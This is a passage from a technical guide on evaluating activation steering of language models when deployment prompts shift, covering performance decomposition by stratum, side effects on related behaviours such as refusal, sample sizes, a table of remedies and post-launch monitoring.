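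In general, let p_k and q_k be stratum k's shares of the fitting and deployment prompts, and let r_k and r_k' be its old and new success rates. The change in overall success is

Σ_k (q_k − p_k) r_k + Σ_k q_k (r_k' − r_k).

The first sum, −20 points here, is the effect of the mix, and the second, −17 points, is the change within strata. This is a version of the 1973 Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes as a standard tool for explaining disparities between groups.

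Suppose the sample contains 60 chats and 140 transcripts:

| | Short chats | Long transcripts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on fitting prompts | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Expected in deployment from the mix alone | 90% | 50% | 62% |
| Measured in deployment | 87% (52 of 60) | 27% (38 of 140) | 45% |
| Contribution to the 17-point gap | 1 point | 16 points | 17 points |

The drop for chats is within sampling error, so the builder can leave steering on chats unchanged. Steering was already weak on transcripts during fitting, and the change in mix exposed this. It is weaker still on the new transcripts.

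The builder needs new labeled transcripts because the old ones no longer resemble current transcripts, and should compare the class means of the two sets before refitting. Reweighting the existing prompts toward transcripts would give the outdated ones more influence. Reweighting, or fitting a separate vector for transcripts, could work if the mix of prompts were the only problem.

If steering succeeded on 50 percent of transcripts again, overall success would return to only about 61 percent. To reach 80 percent overall, steering would have to succeed on about 77 percent of transcripts. If a written instruction already does that, repairing the vector is probably not worth the effort.

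The split depends on which change we apply first. If we apply the new success rates before the new mix, the change within strata accounts for only 7 of the 37 points lost since fitting, and the mix for 30. Calculating the mix effect first is more convenient because it gives a prediction before anyone labels deployment prompts. We should choose the remedy based on the success rates for each stratum, which do not depend on the order.

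Some deployment prompts may have no counterpart in the fitting data at all. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by comparing old and new error rates only on inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions. Their method splits the drop into three parts, each of which suggests a remedy:

- If familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, reweight the existing data.
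- If performance on shared inputs has changed, collect new labels or look for features whose relation to the label is more stable.
- If the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before, collect examples of those inputs.

The method uses a classifier that distinguishes the two distributions to find the inputs they share, so it does not require named strata. With named strata, a change within a stratum may still reflect a hidden change in its mix of inputs, for example if the new transcripts are mostly in another language. Splitting the stratum further, in this case by language, would reveal this.

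### Related behaviors

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should preserve: general abilities, behaviors closely related to the target, and those related behaviors on shifted inputs. For an intervention that reduces refusals of harmless requests, the most important related behavior is refusing harmful ones. They surveyed 12 papers on steering and found that only two tested related behaviors and none tested them on shifted inputs.

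The builder should expect some side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward around 50 behaviors each and scored the output on 67 behaviors. Each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviors on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

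Comparing steering vectors predicts their side effects too poorly to replace measuring them. Cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternatives explained 23 percent. No symmetric measure can work well, because steering toward one trait often affects a second trait differently from how steering toward the second affects the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Low similarity to the refusal direction also did not show that a vector was safe.

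Using only the unsteered model, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behavior in 68 to 78 percent of cases. These predictions are accurate enough to help choose what to test first, but not to replace testing. They used six kinds of prompt, from coding problems to borderline-harmful requests, because a side effect can appear only on prompts where the behavior can occur.

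### Sample sizes

For a success rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 prompts, 7 with 200 and 5 with 400. These numbers apply to each stratum separately, so a builder who wants a 10-point margin in each of five strata needs about 500 prompts.

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for samples of more than 30. After 100 trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 percent, which could mean 300 harmful answers from 10,000 harmful requests a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The rule also works only if the scorer would have noticed any failure.

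The normal approximation is unreliable in small strata. If all 20 prompts in a stratum succeed, it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0 and 100 percent, runs from 84 to 100 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation below a few hundred data points and finds that bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed data, also do poorly. For the 200 prompts in the example, the normal and Wilson intervals are almost the same.

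Related prompts give less information than independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Suppose the 200 deployment prompts came from 20 users with ten prompts each, and results for the same user had a correlation of 0.3. The sample would be as informative as 54 independent prompts, and the standard error would rise from 3.5 to 6.8 points.

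Comparisons are more precise when both versions of the model receive the same prompts. Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, only the steered model succeeds on 60, only the unsteered model on 10, and both on 30. Steering then adds 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 4.5 if each version had been tested on a separate sample of 200 prompts. Pairing also shows the 10 prompts on which steering removed the desired behavior.

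Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ between two versions. For a 5 percent false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, it is

n ≈ 7.85 · (variance of the paired differences) / δ².

If the two versions disagree on 35 percent of prompts, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 270 prompts and a 5-point difference about 1,100. A sample of 200 is therefore large enough to detect a serious failure but too small to reliably rank two similar methods.

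Comparing class statistics requires enough examples of both classes in every stratum. He et al. required at least 50 examples of each class per stratum to fit an eraser, and 20 to score a probe on the radiographs. These are reasonable minimums, but their chest-tube results suggest that estimating a direction well takes more examples.

### Choosing a remedy

The builder should set the required success rate and the acceptable side effects before seeing the results. The builder should also hold back part of the deployment sample until after any repair, because a repaired intervention will look better than it is on the prompts that guided the repair.

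| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success falls, but success within each stratum does not | The mix has changed | The old success rates with the new shares predict the drop | Reweight, or fit a separate vector for the weak stratum |
| Success falls within one stratum | The two classes have moved differently | Labeled class means give d ≠ d' | Refit on new labeled prompts from that stratum |
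| A probe or selection rule fails, but the vector still works | Both classes have moved together | d and d' are about equal | Use a domain map that allows for class proportions |
| A translation transfers, but a mean-and-covariance map does not | The map distorts a shared shift, or its covariances are inaccurate | Compare d − d' with Wd − d', and refit on half the prompts | Use the translation, or more prompts and shrinkage |
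| Steered replies drift toward one topic | The fitting classes have different topic mixes | Count the topics in each class | Balance the classes and refit |
| The target improves, but a related behavior gets worse | The edit is too strong or affects too many prompts | Test several strengths on the related behavior | Lower the strength or limit where the edit applies |
| Random directions work about as well | The effect is not specific to the concept | Match the disturbance on neutral prompts | Discard the vector |
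| No strength beats a written instruction within the agreed limits | Steering is the wrong tool for this use | Compare both on the same deployment prompts | Use the instruction, or fine-tune if it also falls short |

Prompting should be the default when it meets the requirements. Fine-tuning makes more sense when prompting is too weak and the builder has enough examples from all the important strata. Fine-tuning needs the same tests, because training on one kind of text can reverse a model's answers on another.

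Steering is still worth using when an application needs adjustable strength or a stronger effect than a prompt can give. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a learned method that adjusts its strength at each token reached a concept gain of 1.31 on the smaller model in English, compared with 0.96 for the written prompt. It also lost more relevance (0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for the prompt), but that might be acceptable in some applications.

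### Monitoring after launch

Each stratum's share is easy to track continuously. When the shares change, the builder can update the expected overall success rate without new labels by weighting each stratum's latest success rate by its new share. In the example, each 10-point rise in the share of transcripts should lower overall success by about 6 points at the measured rates.

If the mean or variance of unlabeled activations within a stratum moves well outside its usual range, the builder should label new prompts from that stratum before changing the intervention. Model confidence can also provide a warning. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples, then use the share of new examples above it to estimate accuracy on the new data. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as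 those from earlier methods on their image and text benchmarks, but they also prove that the method must fail for some shifts.

Monitoring should therefore include labeling a small random sample of prompts, even when there are no alerts. Labeling 50 prompts a week gives about 200 a month, enough to notice a drop like the one in the example. A new model version, chat template or system prompt can change the activations abruptly, so each of these changes is a reason to repeat the test before release.
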